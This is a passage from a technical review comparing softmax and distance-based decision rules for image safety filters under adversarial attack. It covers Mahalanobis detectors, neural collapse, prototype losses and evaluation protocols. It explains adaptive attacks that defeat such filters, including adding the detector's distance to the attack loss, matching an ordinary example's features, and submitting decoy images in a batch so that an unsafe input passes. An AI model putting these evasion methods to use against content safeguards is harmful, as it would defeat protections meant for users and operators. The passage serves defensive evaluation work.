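A distance rule can reject inputs that are too far from every class centre, which seems to give it a protection that softmax lacks. The detector proposed by Lee and colleagues in 2018 does this using the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre. The full version combines distances from several network layers using learned weights. Before measuring, it also shifts the image slightly towards the nearest class, which helps separate normal images from abnormal ones.

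The detector did very well against static attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, it rated a random normal image as more typical than a random attacked one 92 to almost 100 percent of the time, depending on the attack. When Lee and colleagues tuned it using only the simplest attack, the range was 78 to almost 100 percent.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses this detector as a baseline and states the assumption behind it, that adversarial changes typically push inputs away from the natural data. Static attacks often do this because it improves their softmax loss. For example, the filter might allow only inputs within 2.96 of the safe centre. Starting from the earlier unsafe input at (3, 1), an attack that increases the softmax probability of "safe" moves the features parallel to the line from the unsafe centre to the safe one, and the probability keeps rising however far they go. The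 attack might end at (−3, −2), which is 3.6 from the safe centre, so the filter would reject the input. An attack that stopped a third of the way along the same path would end at (1, 0) and pass.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a related weakness in tests of detectors. Some standard attacks produce images with abnormally high confidence, and others produce images abnormally close to the decision boundary. A detector can easily catch both kinds, but an adaptive attacker can aim for an image with normal confidence.

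Lee and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which the attacker knew the class means and covariance and used them to generate images that minimised the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. The detector still distinguished them from real images better than rival detectors did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that their method was robust to the attacks.

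This is a weak test, because an attacker normally wants to get a particular picture past the classifier, not noise. The attack also did not target the whole detector, because the loss they minimised left out the shift that the detector applies before measuring, which they found very useful for catching the noise images.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, ran a more demanding adaptive test, but on an unusual kind of adversarial image. The attacker makes a large, visible change and tries to keep the classifier's original, correct label even though people can no longer recognise the picture, whereas most attacks make a small change to alter the label. In a pilot with five participants, people identified 88 percent of mildly altered CIFAR-10 images and about 8 percent of the most heavily altered ones, while the classifier gave all of them their original labels.

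With the threshold set to reject 5 percent of clean images, a Mahalanobis detector caught all of the adversarial images, while two detectors based on the classifier's outputs caught none. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attacker's loss, with a weight that sets how strongly the attack pulls the features back towards the class centre.

| Weight on the distance | Images that kept their label | Images that the detector caught |
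| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (attacker unaware of the detector) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% |

The smallest weight defeated the detector without making the changes to the images smaller. Too large a weight spoiled the attack, but an attacker can choose a smaller one.

Lee and colleagues argued that it is a strong assumption that an attacker has the means and covariance, because calculating them requires information about the training data. Borji's results weaken that argument, because the same images also evaded a second detector that was fitted to different data and whose parameters the attack had not used. The attacker still needed the encoder to compute gradients, but the encoder in a safety filter is often public.

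More elaborate detectors also failed. When the attack targeted only the last layer, a detector that used an earlier layer caught 22 percent of the images, but targeting both layers reduced this to zero. Giving each class its own covariance didn't help. With a vision transformer in place of the ResNet, the detector caught only 43 percent of the images even when the attacker didn't know about it, and almost none when the attacker did.

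The result applies less directly to ordinary attacks, which try to change the label. They must move the features to another class, whereas an attacker who wants to keep the label only has to bring them back towards the class they came from. Borji did not test an ordinary attack by an attacker who knows the rule, and the evidence is one single-author preprint. The result does show that Mahalanobis distance is as easy to differentiate as any other score.

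Newer detectors may still be vulnerable to attackers who know the rule. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical scans, describes Mahalanobis detection as good against typical white-box attacks but vulnerable to adaptive ones. It proposes adding random noise to the scan and checking how the prediction changes, on the grounds that attacks which survive noise are hard to create. Tramèr and colleagues had created such attacks six years earlier against a different noise-based detector, reducing its detection rate from a claimed 71 percent to zero.

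### Why matching an ordinary example works

The attack that defeated the generative classifier on CIFAR-10 did not use the decision rule, and neither did the grey-box attack that Croce and colleagues used on NSFW detectors. Rejection also fails if an altered image has exactly the same features as an accepted one, because a rule based only on features will accept both.

In practice the match is approximate, and the rule determines how close it must be. Suppose the attacker copies a safe input with features (0.5, 0). The nearest-centre rule in the example tolerates an error of up to 1.79 in any direction, while a filter that accepts only inputs within 1.5 of the safe centre tolerates up to 1.00. Rejection makes the attack harder, but an attacker who can place the features freely can meet either requirement. A defender can also apply the rule to several layers, or to information that doesn't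 come from the encoder, so that the attacker has to match all of these inputs.

A robust encoder makes the attack harder because it limits how far the features can move when the input changes slightly. Changing the rule can help only when the encoder already restricts the attacker to distances comparable with the rules' margins. For the unsafe input at (3, 1), the margin is 0.89 under the nearest-centre rule and 1.66 under the strict filter with radius 1.5. If the attacker can move the features by 5 in any direction, the input gets past both. If the attacker can move them by only 1, the strict filter still blocks the input and the nearest-centre rule doesn't, although the strict filter also blocks far more safe inputs.

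The evidence that robust encoders resist matching is weaker than the argument for it. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that it is hard to give an image the internal representation of another class when the model is adversarially trained. They expected their own matching attack on the noise-based detector to fail against such a model, but left the test to readers. Borji did evade a Mahalanobis detector on an adversarially trained network, again reducing detection from 100 percent to zero. This doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues' finding, because Borji's images kept their class and didn't have to match the representation of another.

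### A fair comparison of two rules

In a fair test, the two rules share a frozen encoder and a set of labelled examples. The tester sets each threshold using safe inputs that were not used to fit the rules, so that both rules block the same share of them, say 5 percent. Borji initially set the threshold for a detector with a separate covariance for each class on the same data used to fit it. The detector appeared to catch every adaptive attack, but it also rejected 77 percent of new clean images. With a properly set threshold, its robustness disappeared. Li and colleagues also set their thresholds on training data, so their detectors' true false-positive rates may have exceeded the stated 5 percent. More safe inputs make the measured rate more precise. With 1,000 of them, a measured rate of 5 percent has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

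Next, the tester attacks each rule through its own score. For softmax, this is the difference between the two logits. For the nearest-centre rule, it is the difference between the squared distances to the two centres. If the filter also rejects unusual inputs, the attack must also keep the distance below the rejection threshold. *USAD* (2026) gives a current example, though for a different kind of detector. Its adaptive attack has full access to the classifier and the detector, and maximises the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic. Combining two goals like this can make an attack harder to optimise, so it is sensible to also try feature matching, which pursues both goals at once.

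The limit on input changes should be the same for both rules, but the number of attack steps can differ. If one rule's score is harder to optimise, stopping both attacks after 20 steps would favour that rule. It is better to keep adding steps and random restarts until neither result changes.

A tester can check whether an attack is failing for the wrong reasons by raising the limit until the attack should succeed on every input, and by running a black-box attack that queries the complete filter. If either check suggests gradient masking, the tester needs a better attack before comparing the rules.

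An evaluation should report the miss rate after attack, as a share of all unsafe inputs, alongside the miss rate before attack and the shared false-positive rate. An unsafe input counts as missed if any of the attacks gets it past the filter. Suppose the filter misses 10 of 100 unsafe inputs before any attack, an attack through the rule's own score gets 50 more past it, and feature matching gets another 15 past it. The miss rate after attack is then 75 percent. If only the first attack were reported, the rate would be 60 percent, and a rival rule with a true miss rate of 70 percent would wrongly look worse.

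## Does measuring distance instead of a dot product weaken an attack?

Kai Wang's June 2026 preprint, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, makes the most direct recent case that measuring distance instead of a dot product weakens an attack. Wang argues that when the features move, a softmax head's scores change a lot while distances to a centre change less, so the same attack should do less damage to a distance rule. Wang and the other researchers discussed below tested general image classifiers, not safety filters.

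### Two measures of sensitivity

Wang defines sensitivity as the change in a class's score divided by the original score. Let z be the features, w the weight vector of a class and ε the movement that the attacker causes. The dot product changes by w·ε, so its sensitivity is

$$S_{\text{dot}} = \frac{|w\cdot\varepsilon|}{|w\cdot z|} = \frac{|\varepsilon|\,|\cos\gamma|}{|z|\,|\cos\theta|}$$

Here γ is the angle between the movement and w, and θ is the angle between the features and w. The length of w cancels.

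A movement of length |ε| can change the distance to a centre m by at most |ε|, so

$$S_{\text{dist}} \le \frac{|\varepsilon|}{|z-m|}$$

The dot product is certain to be at least as sensitive when S_dot reaches this upper limit, which happens when |z||cos θ| ≤ |cos γ||z − m|. Wang then simplifies the condition. If φ is the angle between the features and the centre, |z − m| is at least |z| sin φ, the shortest distance from z to the line through the origin and the centre. It is therefore enough that

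$$|\cos\theta| \le |\cos\gamma|\,\sin\varphi$$

The number of features matters because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. For d features, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.58 with three features and 0.02 with 2,048. With many features, |cos θ| is therefore close to 0 and sin φ close to 1, so the condition almost always holds for any fixed γ. If the attacker's movement were random too, cos γ would be just as small and the condition would hold only about half the time. But an attacker who follows gradients doesn't move the features at random, so holding γ fixed is reasonable.

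Wang also measured the angles in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On average, the features were 66.8 degrees from the weight vector of the correct class and 90.0 degrees from those of the other classes, with a standard deviation of 3.0 degrees for the latter. With these figures, the condition holds for the correct class if the movement is within about 66 degrees of the weight vector or its opposite. For a typical wrong class, the limit is 87 degrees. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for every correct one, so any average over classes depends mostly on the wrong ones.

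### Large changes in small numbers

The dot product for a wrong class is close to zero, so almost any movement changes it by a large percentage. That percentage is a poor guide to whether the wrong class will overtake the correct one, which depends on the gap between their scores. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves a condition for linear classifiers that depends on this gap and not on the size of either score. The classifier's decision cannot change while the gap between the highest score and each other score exceeds the size of the attack times the length of the difference between their weight vectors.

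In the earlier example, the safe centre is at (0, 0), the unsafe centre at (4, 2) and an unsafe input at (3, 1). Suppose an attacker moves the features 0.2 straight towards the boundary. The table gives four ways of scoring the unsafe class.

| Score for the unsafe class | Before | After | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product plus bias (the safe class scores 0) | 4.00 | 3.11 | 22% |
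| The same, with 10 added to both classes' scores | 14.00 | 13.11 | 6% |
| Distance to the unsafe centre | 1.41 | 1.61 | 14% |
| Squared distance to the unsafe centre | 2.00 | 2.58 | 29% |

If the safe class is scored by the matching method, all four methods agree on every input, and the margin is 0.89 each time. Distance looks less sensitive than the dot product in the first row but more sensitive than the dot product in the second. Squaring the distance doubles the change.

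Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers only individual class scores and leaves open the effect on the final prediction. Distance can have no general advantage here, because for any fixed features and centres, some dot-product head gives the same predictions. A distance head can still be more robust than the learned head it replaces, but only if its boundary is better placed.

### The rule or the encoder?

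Wang reports that simple distance classifiers were significantly more robust than softmax classifiers, including in a comparison of ResNet-34 networks trained without attacked images. If each network learned its features under its own head, the result combines the effects of the decision rule and the training. The training probably matters, because in a ResNet-50 that Wang trained with a distance head, the features were on average 101 degrees from the centres of wrong classes, compared with 90 degrees from the wrong weight vectors in the softmax network.

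In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) trained small image networks with a softmax head, then froze the encoder and fitted two other heads to the same features. One was a linear support vector machine, which fits a flat boundary with a large margin, and the other stored one prototype per class and chose the nearest. The prototypes started as random training images and were adjusted during training, so they were not class means. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

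Against a single-step attack, the prototype head was the most robust of the three heads on every dataset, and its accuracy on unattacked images was similar to theirs. Its advantage was smaller against stronger attacks. On MNIST, a many-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.2 of its range reduced the accuracy of all three heads to almost zero. The prototype head kept 53 percent accuracy under this attack when the encoder's training also penalised large changes in the features caused by small changes in the input. With that kind of encoder, however, the support vector machine did better than the prototype head on Imagenette under the many-step attack.

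With one prototype per class, the prototype head is also a linear rule. So the experiment compares three ways of placing flat boundaries among the same features, and better placement may explain the gain.

The attacks may also account for some of it. Khan and colleagues attacked the softmax head and the support vector machine through an ordinary softmax loss, but attacked the prototype head through its own training loss. In its standard form, that loss divides the difference between two squared distances by their sum, which can push an attack away from the decision boundary. In the example, an unsafe input at (4.4, 2.2) lies slightly beyond the unsafe centre. Moving it farther out increases the loss, so an attack that follows the gradient moves away from the boundary and never reaches it. Using the plain difference between the squared distances would take the attack straight to the boundary.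 It is unclear how often this happened in the experiments, but it is harder to rule out because the many-step attack used only one random start.

The loss that an attack follows can greatly affect how robust a classifier appears. The researchers found that they had mistakenly left the penalty on feature movements in this loss during preliminary tests, which made the classifier appear much more robust than it was.

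Another attack searched for the smallest change that alters the label. With the ordinary encoder on MNIST, it needed an average change of 1.57 for the prototype head and 0.91 for the other two heads. Its results were less stable on Imagenette, where the average for the softmax head rose from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs even though the model had not changed.

### Hybrid centres

Wang expects distance to make similar classes harder to tell apart, because a rule that hardly responds to the small feature changes caused by an attack may also hardly respond to the small differences between those classes. When Wang put a plain distance head on a robust ImageNet model, the head performed poorly on the 1,000 classes. Wang's proposed method therefore keeps the softmax head as a first stage.

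The classifier processes images in batches. Its softmax head gives each image a provisional class, and the classifier averages the features of the images in each provisional class to get that class's batch centre. Each class also has a dataset-level centre, a running average of the features of its training examples that is fixed after training. A learned linear layer, the mixer, combines the two centres into a hybrid centre. The classifier then assigns each image to the class whose hybrid centre is nearest to the image's features.

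Wang first tried using batch centres alone and found that they only appeared robust, because attacks on the softmax head also fooled the new rule. This may be because few images in a batch share a provisional class. In a batch of 64 ImageNet images, if the provisional classes are equally common, an image has about a 94 percent chance of being the only one in its class. The batch centre is then the image's own feature vector, at a distance of zero, so the distance rule chooses the same class as the softmax head. The dataset-level centres are meant to make the final classification less dependent on the provisional one.

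### Small gains on robust models

Wang added the hybrid rule to published adversarially trained models, then briefly trained them further on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points. The top-ranked model at the time on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, improved from 74.1 to 76.4 percent. The model ranked 43rd gained the most, rising from 58.0 to 63.6 percent.

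All four CIFAR-10 models lost 1.1 to 2.5 points of clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images). Adversarial training can itself trade clean accuracy for robustness, so a fair comparison would need a softmax model with the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robustness rose by only 0.4 to 1.8 points. Wang tested a quarter of the 10,000 test images, so 0.4 points is ten images. On ImageNet, with attacks limited to 4/255, robustness rose by 1.5 to 2.7 points.

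Wang compared the hybrids with the original models, which hadn't received the extra training. Without a softmax head trained for equally long on the same attacked images, it's hard to know how much of the gain comes from the decision rule and how much from the training. Tests of partial versions on one ImageNet model help a little in separating the two.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
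| --- | --- | --- |
| Original softmax head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full hybrid | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without the dataset-level centres | 78.4% | 58.4% |
| Without the mixer | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Distance step alone | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full hybrid, with a dot product as the last step | 73.1% | 55.3% |

If the partial versions had the same extra training, that training alone did little for this model. Distance alone did not help either, since the version with only the distance step lost 3.2 points of robust accuracy.

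Wang treats the last row as evidence for distance because the full hybrid lost its gain when a dot product replaced distance. But a plain dot product lacks the bias term, −½|m|², that would make it equivalent to distance. Without that term, centres far from the origin tend to get higher scores, which could explain why accuracy fell by almost five points even without an attack.

The largest gain for a plain distance head is 4.6 points on CIFAR-100, which Wang measured after replacing the last layer of one robust model. Wang used a single attack guided by the gradient of a softmax loss, and that gradient can nearly vanish when the scores are distances, which weakens the attack. Against several attacks, the hybrid gained only 0.8 points on the same model. The two gains have different baselines, but the gap between them is a reason to repeat the 4.6-point test with an attack that targets the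 distances directly.

The preprint seems to have no independent replication or published criticism yet. The experiment by Khan and colleagues is the closest thing to an outside test, but it doesn't cover the hybrid rule or adversarially trained models.

### The Mixed Surrogate Attack

Ordinary gradient attacks work poorly against the hybrid rule because it assigns each image wholly to one provisional class. A tiny change to an image usually leaves that class the same, so the attacker gets no gradient through the assignment. If the class switches, the batch centres jump, and the gradient from the previous step may no longer be useful. A common remedy is to run the classifier unchanged but compute the gradient through a smooth approximation. Wang used this remedy but considered it insufficient because the jumps remain.

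The Mixed Surrogate Attack instead builds adversarial images on two substitute models and transfers them to the real model. One substitute is the softmax head alone, since fooling it can change the provisional class and shift the batch centres. The other is a smooth copy of the hybrid, in which each image contributes to every batch centre in proportion to its softmax probabilities. Wang also ran Square Attack, a black-box attack, on the real model.

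This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test. Besides a softmax loss, it uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores and so avoids vanishing softmax gradients. But the gradient attacks are still transfer attacks, and *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a modified model can look robust to adversarial images made on the original model only because its weaknesses are different. The smooth copy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

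The details of a transfer attack can also decide the result. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-examined a defence that inserted an extra processing stage between a robust encoder and its head. The original model, without that stage, had 53.9 percent robust accuracy. When they used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, on the original model and transferred the resulting images, the defended model appeared to reach 60.9 percent. But by default AutoAttack returns the unaltered image when an attack fails, and the original model was robust enough that most of the transferred images were clean. After they changed the attack to push every image as far as it could, the defended model scored 52.2 percent, slightly below the original.

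Wang's softmax substitutes are also robust, and the protocol does not specify what happens to images that fail to fool them. If the attack passes these images to the hybrid unaltered, the hybrid will look more robust than it is.

The way Wang combines the attacks could have the same effect. Wang reports the lowest accuracy under any single attack, so an image misclassified only under a weaker attack still counts as correct.

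Wang also cut the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. This raised the measured accuracies about half a point above those on the public leaderboard. Wang argues that the comparison is still fair because every model had the same settings, but fewer steps favour whichever rule is harder to optimise against. The half-point increase is also larger than the smallest gain on CIFAR-100.

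The protocol omits the two attacks that worked best against earlier distance defences. One directly minimises the distance to a wrong class's centre, and the other matches the features of an ordinary image from another class. Past results for defences that adapt to their inputs are another reason for caution. Croce and colleagues tested nine that run an optimisation for each input and found that all were less robust than reported, and that four made an already robust model weaker.

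### When a verdict depends on the rest of the batch

With hybrid centres, whether an image passes can depend on the other images in its batch. In the two-class example, suppose each hybrid centre is halfway between the stored centre and the batch centre, and the safe inputs in the batch average (0, 0). An unsafe input at (2.2, 0.8) is the only one the first stage labels unsafe. The unsafe hybrid centre is then (3.1, 1.4), which is 1.1 from the input, while the safe one is 2.3 away, so the filter blocks the input.

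An attacker could submit nine blatantly unsafe images with features (6, 3) alongside the input. These images move the unsafe hybrid centre to (4.8, 2.4), which is 3.1 away from the input, so the safe centre is now nearer and the input passes. The filter blocks the nine decoys, but that may matter very little to the attacker. A learned mixer could weaken or strengthen this effect, and Wang did not test such an attack.

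Croce and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to influence one image in a batch or all of them. Both cases matter for a safety filter, because a forum user typically controls one upload among many, while someone with a network of fake accounts might control most of a batch. Wang's protocol does not distinguish between the two cases.

Even without an attacker, a filter's batches would differ from those in the experiments. Image benchmarks tend to have about equal numbers of each class, but unsafe inputs are usually rare in practice. If 5 percent of inputs are unsafe, a batch of 64 contains about three on average, and about 4 percent of batches contain none. The unsafe batch centre would depend on a few images, or on false alarms alone if the batch had no unsafe inputs. A filter in front of a chatbot may have only one prompt to classify at a time. Appeals would also be harder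 to handle, because the operator would have to store the whole batch to reproduce a verdict.

Using test inputs to update a classifier's statistics doesn't necessarily make it more robust. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) describes a defence that keeps only the most robust feature directions. The version that recalculated those directions from test images did worse under transfer attacks than the fixed version. Wang's tests of partial versions don't isolate the batch centres, so it is unknown how much of the hybrid's gain depends on them. An operator could prevent other users' inputs from affecting a verdict by processing each input alongside the same fixed set of reference images, but that version would need its own robustness test.

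## Does training features to gather around class centres make a classifier robust?

A distance rule should work best when each class's features lie close to their own centre and far from the other centres. Some researchers have therefore trained encoders to arrange features this way, hoping that an attacker would have to push them farther. An operator who does the same has to retrain the large network, which swapping only the rule avoids. The experiments below all used general image classifiers, not safety filters.

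### Neural collapse

Ordinary softmax training produces much of this arrangement by itself if it goes on long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network on seven datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the softmax probability of the correct class can always move closer to 1. They observed four changes, which they called neural collapse:

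1. The features of each class shrink towards the class centre until they hardly vary.
2. The centres spread out evenly. Seen from the average of all the centres, they are equally far away, and every pair forms the same angle, which is as wide as possible. With C classes, the cosine of this angle is −1/(C − 1), so with ten classes the angle is 96.4 degrees.
3. The softmax weight vector of each class comes to point from that average towards the class's centre.
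4. The softmax rule gives nearly the same verdicts as the nearest-centre rule.

Papyan and colleagues checked for the fourth change on test images. The share of images on which the two rules disagreed fell towards zero during training.

The fourth change follows from the second and third. The centres all have the same length when measured from their average, so the class with the largest dot product also has the nearest centre. Papyan and colleagues prove that the best softmax head for fully collapsed features has weights proportional to these centres, with matching biases.

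For a filter with two classes, the second change is very little evidence of collapse. If the classes have equally many examples, the average lies halfway between the two centres, so they are always equally far from it in opposite directions. Only the tightness of the two groups and the direction of the weights can show whether such a filter has collapsed.

### Why agreement on clean images is not robustness

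Papyan and colleagues claimed that collapse makes networks more robust. They tested this with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that alters a network's classification, on 100 test images for each of 21 combinations of dataset and network. They divided the size of each change by the size of the image and averaged the results. This average rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 across the combinations between the point where a network first made almost no training errors and the end of training. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few combinations must account for most of the gain.

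The test compares earlier and later versions of the same network, so it can't separate the effect of collapse from the other effects of longer training. It also uses only one attack, DeepFool, which can show that a change of some size fools a network but can't rule out that a smaller change would too. If DeepFool searches less effectively on the later versions, they will look more robust than they are.

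The theoretical argument covers only random noise, not an attacker who chooses the direction in which the features shift. Papyan and colleagues prove that evenly spread centres minimise errors when weak noise shifts the features with equal strength in every direction.

Agreement between the two rules on clean inputs doesn't make the classifier robust either. In the earlier example, suppose training has gathered the safe features tightly around (0, 0) and the unsafe ones around (4, 2). The nearest-centre rule and the learned head, which blocks when the first feature exceeds 2, then agree on every clean input. If an attack moves an unsafe input's features to (2.5, −1), the nearest-centre rule lets it through and the head blocks it. At (1.5, 3), the nearest-centre rule blocks it and the head lets it through. At (0.5, 0), both let it through. Tests on clean inputs show only how the rules behave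 where clean features lie, and an attacker can move the features elsewhere or to the wrong centre.

If the collapse is complete, the two rules have the same boundary, because the argument from equal lengths holds for any features, including those of attacked inputs. Replacing the softmax head with the nearest-centre rule then changes none of the filter's verdicts, even under attack.

### Features that leap between centres

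Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked collapsed networks directly. They trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Their main attack changed each pixel by up to 8/255, in ten steps (five on Imagenette) that increased the softmax loss. It reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely disturbed the collapse, which is consistent with the theory.

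When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, the features no longer formed tight groups or evenly spread centres. A pattern reappeared when they grouped the images by the class the network now predicted, with each group's average features pointing in nearly the same direction as the original centre of that wrong class. The attack had moved the features from one class centre to near another.

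This result was not guaranteed, because the attack only moves an image away from its true class, not towards any particular class. Su and colleagues also ran a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class. They sent the images of each class towards the next class in the list, and the attack succeeded every time. The centres of the attacked groups were again separated by equal angles, although their lengths differed and the groups were looser.

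This counts against the nearest-centre rule. The attack doesn't use distances, so it is static with respect to that rule, yet it still moves the features close to a wrong centre. A rejection rule might detect the uneven lengths and looser groups, but an attacker who knows about the rejection can correct for them, as Borji's adaptive attack did.

Adversarial training changed the result. The features of clean and attacked training images collapsed to the same centres, though the attacked features were more scattered. A nearest-centre rule built on these features was also robust to the attacks. However, the networks had learned to classify every attacked training image correctly, so the features of those images were unsurprisingly well sorted by class. On attacked test images, accuracy was below 40 percent and the even arrangement disappeared.

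Collapse isn't necessary for robustness, nor is it enough, since ordinary networks can collapse without being robust. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that can also produce robust networks, penalises any difference between the probabilities a network gives to a clean image and to its attacked version. Su and colleagues trained TRADES networks until they fitted the training data as well as networks given ordinary adversarial training, but the measures of collapse for the TRADES networks remained about ten times farther from zero.

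### A surprisingly robust early layer

Su and colleagues also calculated class centres at each layer of the networks and used them to build a nearest-centre rule for that layer. In ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the early-layer rules correctly classified about 40 percent of the attacked images, all of which the full network got wrong. The figure was similar for training and test images. Accuracy fell quickly in later layers, as the attack's effect on the features grew.

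The early layers of adversarially trained networks did worse, but Su and colleagues caution that the two results are not directly comparable because each network was tested on a different set of images, made to fool that network.

The 40 percent figure does not yet show that a distance rule on an early layer is robust. The attack targeted the network's final output and was not designed to move the early features towards a wrong centre. Borji's early-layer detector failed once the attack also targeted that layer, so the distance rule needs the same kind of test.

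### A loss with fixed centres

Neural collapse is a side effect of softmax training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, proposed training for a similar arrangement directly. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss starts by fixing one centre per class, all equally long and with the smallest angle between any two as large as possible. The centres never move. Training then minimises half the squared distance between an image's features and the centre of its class y:

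$$L = \tfrac12\,|z - m_y|^2$$

To classify a new image, the network picks the nearest centre. Despite the name, the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one.

The softmax loss depends only on the differences between scores. A network can keep lowering it by pushing features farther out, so the features of a class need not gather anywhere. To avoid this, Pang and colleagues proposed a loss that is lowest when a feature is at its class centre, which makes each class's features dense. They argued that this density improves robustness because a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, and a dense group gives the classifier many close neighbours of each example to learn from.

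The neighbours in this argument are close in feature space, but the attacker changes pixels. The loss is calculated only on clean training images, so it doesn't penalise an encoder that places a photograph at one centre and a barely altered copy at another.

The spacing between centres gives little protection. The centres had length 10, so with ten classes any two are 14.9 apart, and features at one centre must move 7.5 to reach the boundary with another. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 1.74, so an encoder that magnifies this change 4.3 times towards the other centre can take the features to the boundary.

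### From 24.8 percent to under 0.5

Pang and colleagues reported large gains on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results with pixel changes of up to 8/255. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Targeted attack, 10 steps | Targeted attack, 50 steps | Untargeted attack, 50 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax loss | 92.9% | 1% or less | 1% or less | 3.6% |
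| Fixed centres in random directions | 92.3% | 43.5% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| Fixed centres, evenly spread | 92.7% | 48.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

On these figures, the distance loss made the network far more robust while barely reducing clean accuracy, and spreading the centres evenly added about six points. Tramèr and colleagues broke this nearest-centre defence by minimising the distance to each wrong centre in turn. At almost the same limit, 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy to below 0.5 percent.

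The two papers describe the first evaluation differently. Pang and colleagues say they adapted their attacks to the defence by using distances in place of the softmax loss. Tramèr and colleagues say the original attacks maximised the softmax loss and that there was no analysis of adaptive attacks. Their own softmax attack gave 24 percent, close to the 24.8 percent in the table, which favours their account.

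If they are right, the spacing of the centres explains why the attacks failed. Two centres 14.9 apart have a squared distance of 222, which is close to the score gap of 200 that left softmax attacks without a gradient. The even spacing was meant to make the classifier robust, but it would then have protected it only from the attack used in the test.

The distance losses that Pang and colleagues describe also have a weakness. Their untargeted attack moves the features away from the correct centre, but not necessarily towards a wrong one. Their results suggest that this makes the attack less effective. When they doubled the limit to 16/255, the 50-step targeted attack left 13.4 percent of images correctly classified and the untargeted one left 17.5 percent. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attacker, so at least 4 percent of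 the images could have been fooled but survived the untargeted attack.

The targeted loss they describe is harder to fault, because it is essentially the one that later broke the defence. Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class as the target, which strengthens the attack a little, but probably not enough to explain a fall from 26.6 percent to under 0.5 percent.

The checks for gradient masking didn't expose the problem. Pang and colleagues ran a black-box attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, and accuracy fell from 57 to 37 percent as they increased the number of queries per step. They took this as support for their white-box result because the black-box figures approached those from the ten-step white-box attack. But both attacks were much too weak, so their similar results were misleading, as they were for the generative classifiers of Li and colleagues.

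Pang and colleagues also combined their loss with adversarial training. Under the 50-step untargeted attack, accuracy rose from 47.8 to 53.5 percent when they trained on targeted attacks, but only from 53.9 to 55.0 percent when they trained on untargeted ones. The figure of under 0.5 percent was measured on the version without adversarial training, so it doesn't refute these gains. But the evaluation overstated that version's robust accuracy by about 24 points, so it is poor evidence for gains of between one and six points.

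### Prototypes with adversarial training

*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method, Adv-DPNP, which includes adversarial training from the start. Each class has a learned prototype that is both its centre and its softmax weight vector. The method rescales all prototypes to the same length at the start of each pass through the training data. With equal lengths and no biases, the softmax and nearest-centre rules assign the same class to every input, attacked or not, so any gain in robustness must come from the training.

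Training combines four loss terms. The first is a softmax loss that trains the network to classify clean and attacked images. The second pulls the features of these images towards the prototype of their class, and the third pushes each prototype away from the nearest prototype of another class. The fourth, borrowed from TRADES, keeps the predicted probabilities for clean and attacked images similar. The method holds the prototypes fixed while it learns to classify attacked images, so that those images don't shift the prototypes out of place.

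Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared this method with others, all on a ResNet-18. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with AutoAttack limited to 8/255. Scatter is the variation within classes divided by the variation between them, so a lower number means tighter, better separated classes.

| Training | Scatter, clean images | Scatter, attacked images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
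| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 0.029 | 0.597 | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 0.082 | 0.161 | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| TRADES | 0.156 | 0.254 | 81.4% | 49.0% |
| Adv-DPNP | 0.059 | 0.084 | 84.6% | 49.2% |

The ordinary network has the tightest groups on clean images but no robustness. Among the robust networks, Adv-DPNP has a much tidier feature space than TRADES, but its robust accuracy is only 0.2 points higher. TRADES has three times as much scatter on attacked images, and its closest weight vectors are 74 degrees apart. The closest two prototypes in Adv-DPNP are 94.5 degrees apart, almost the 96.4 degrees of a perfect arrangement.

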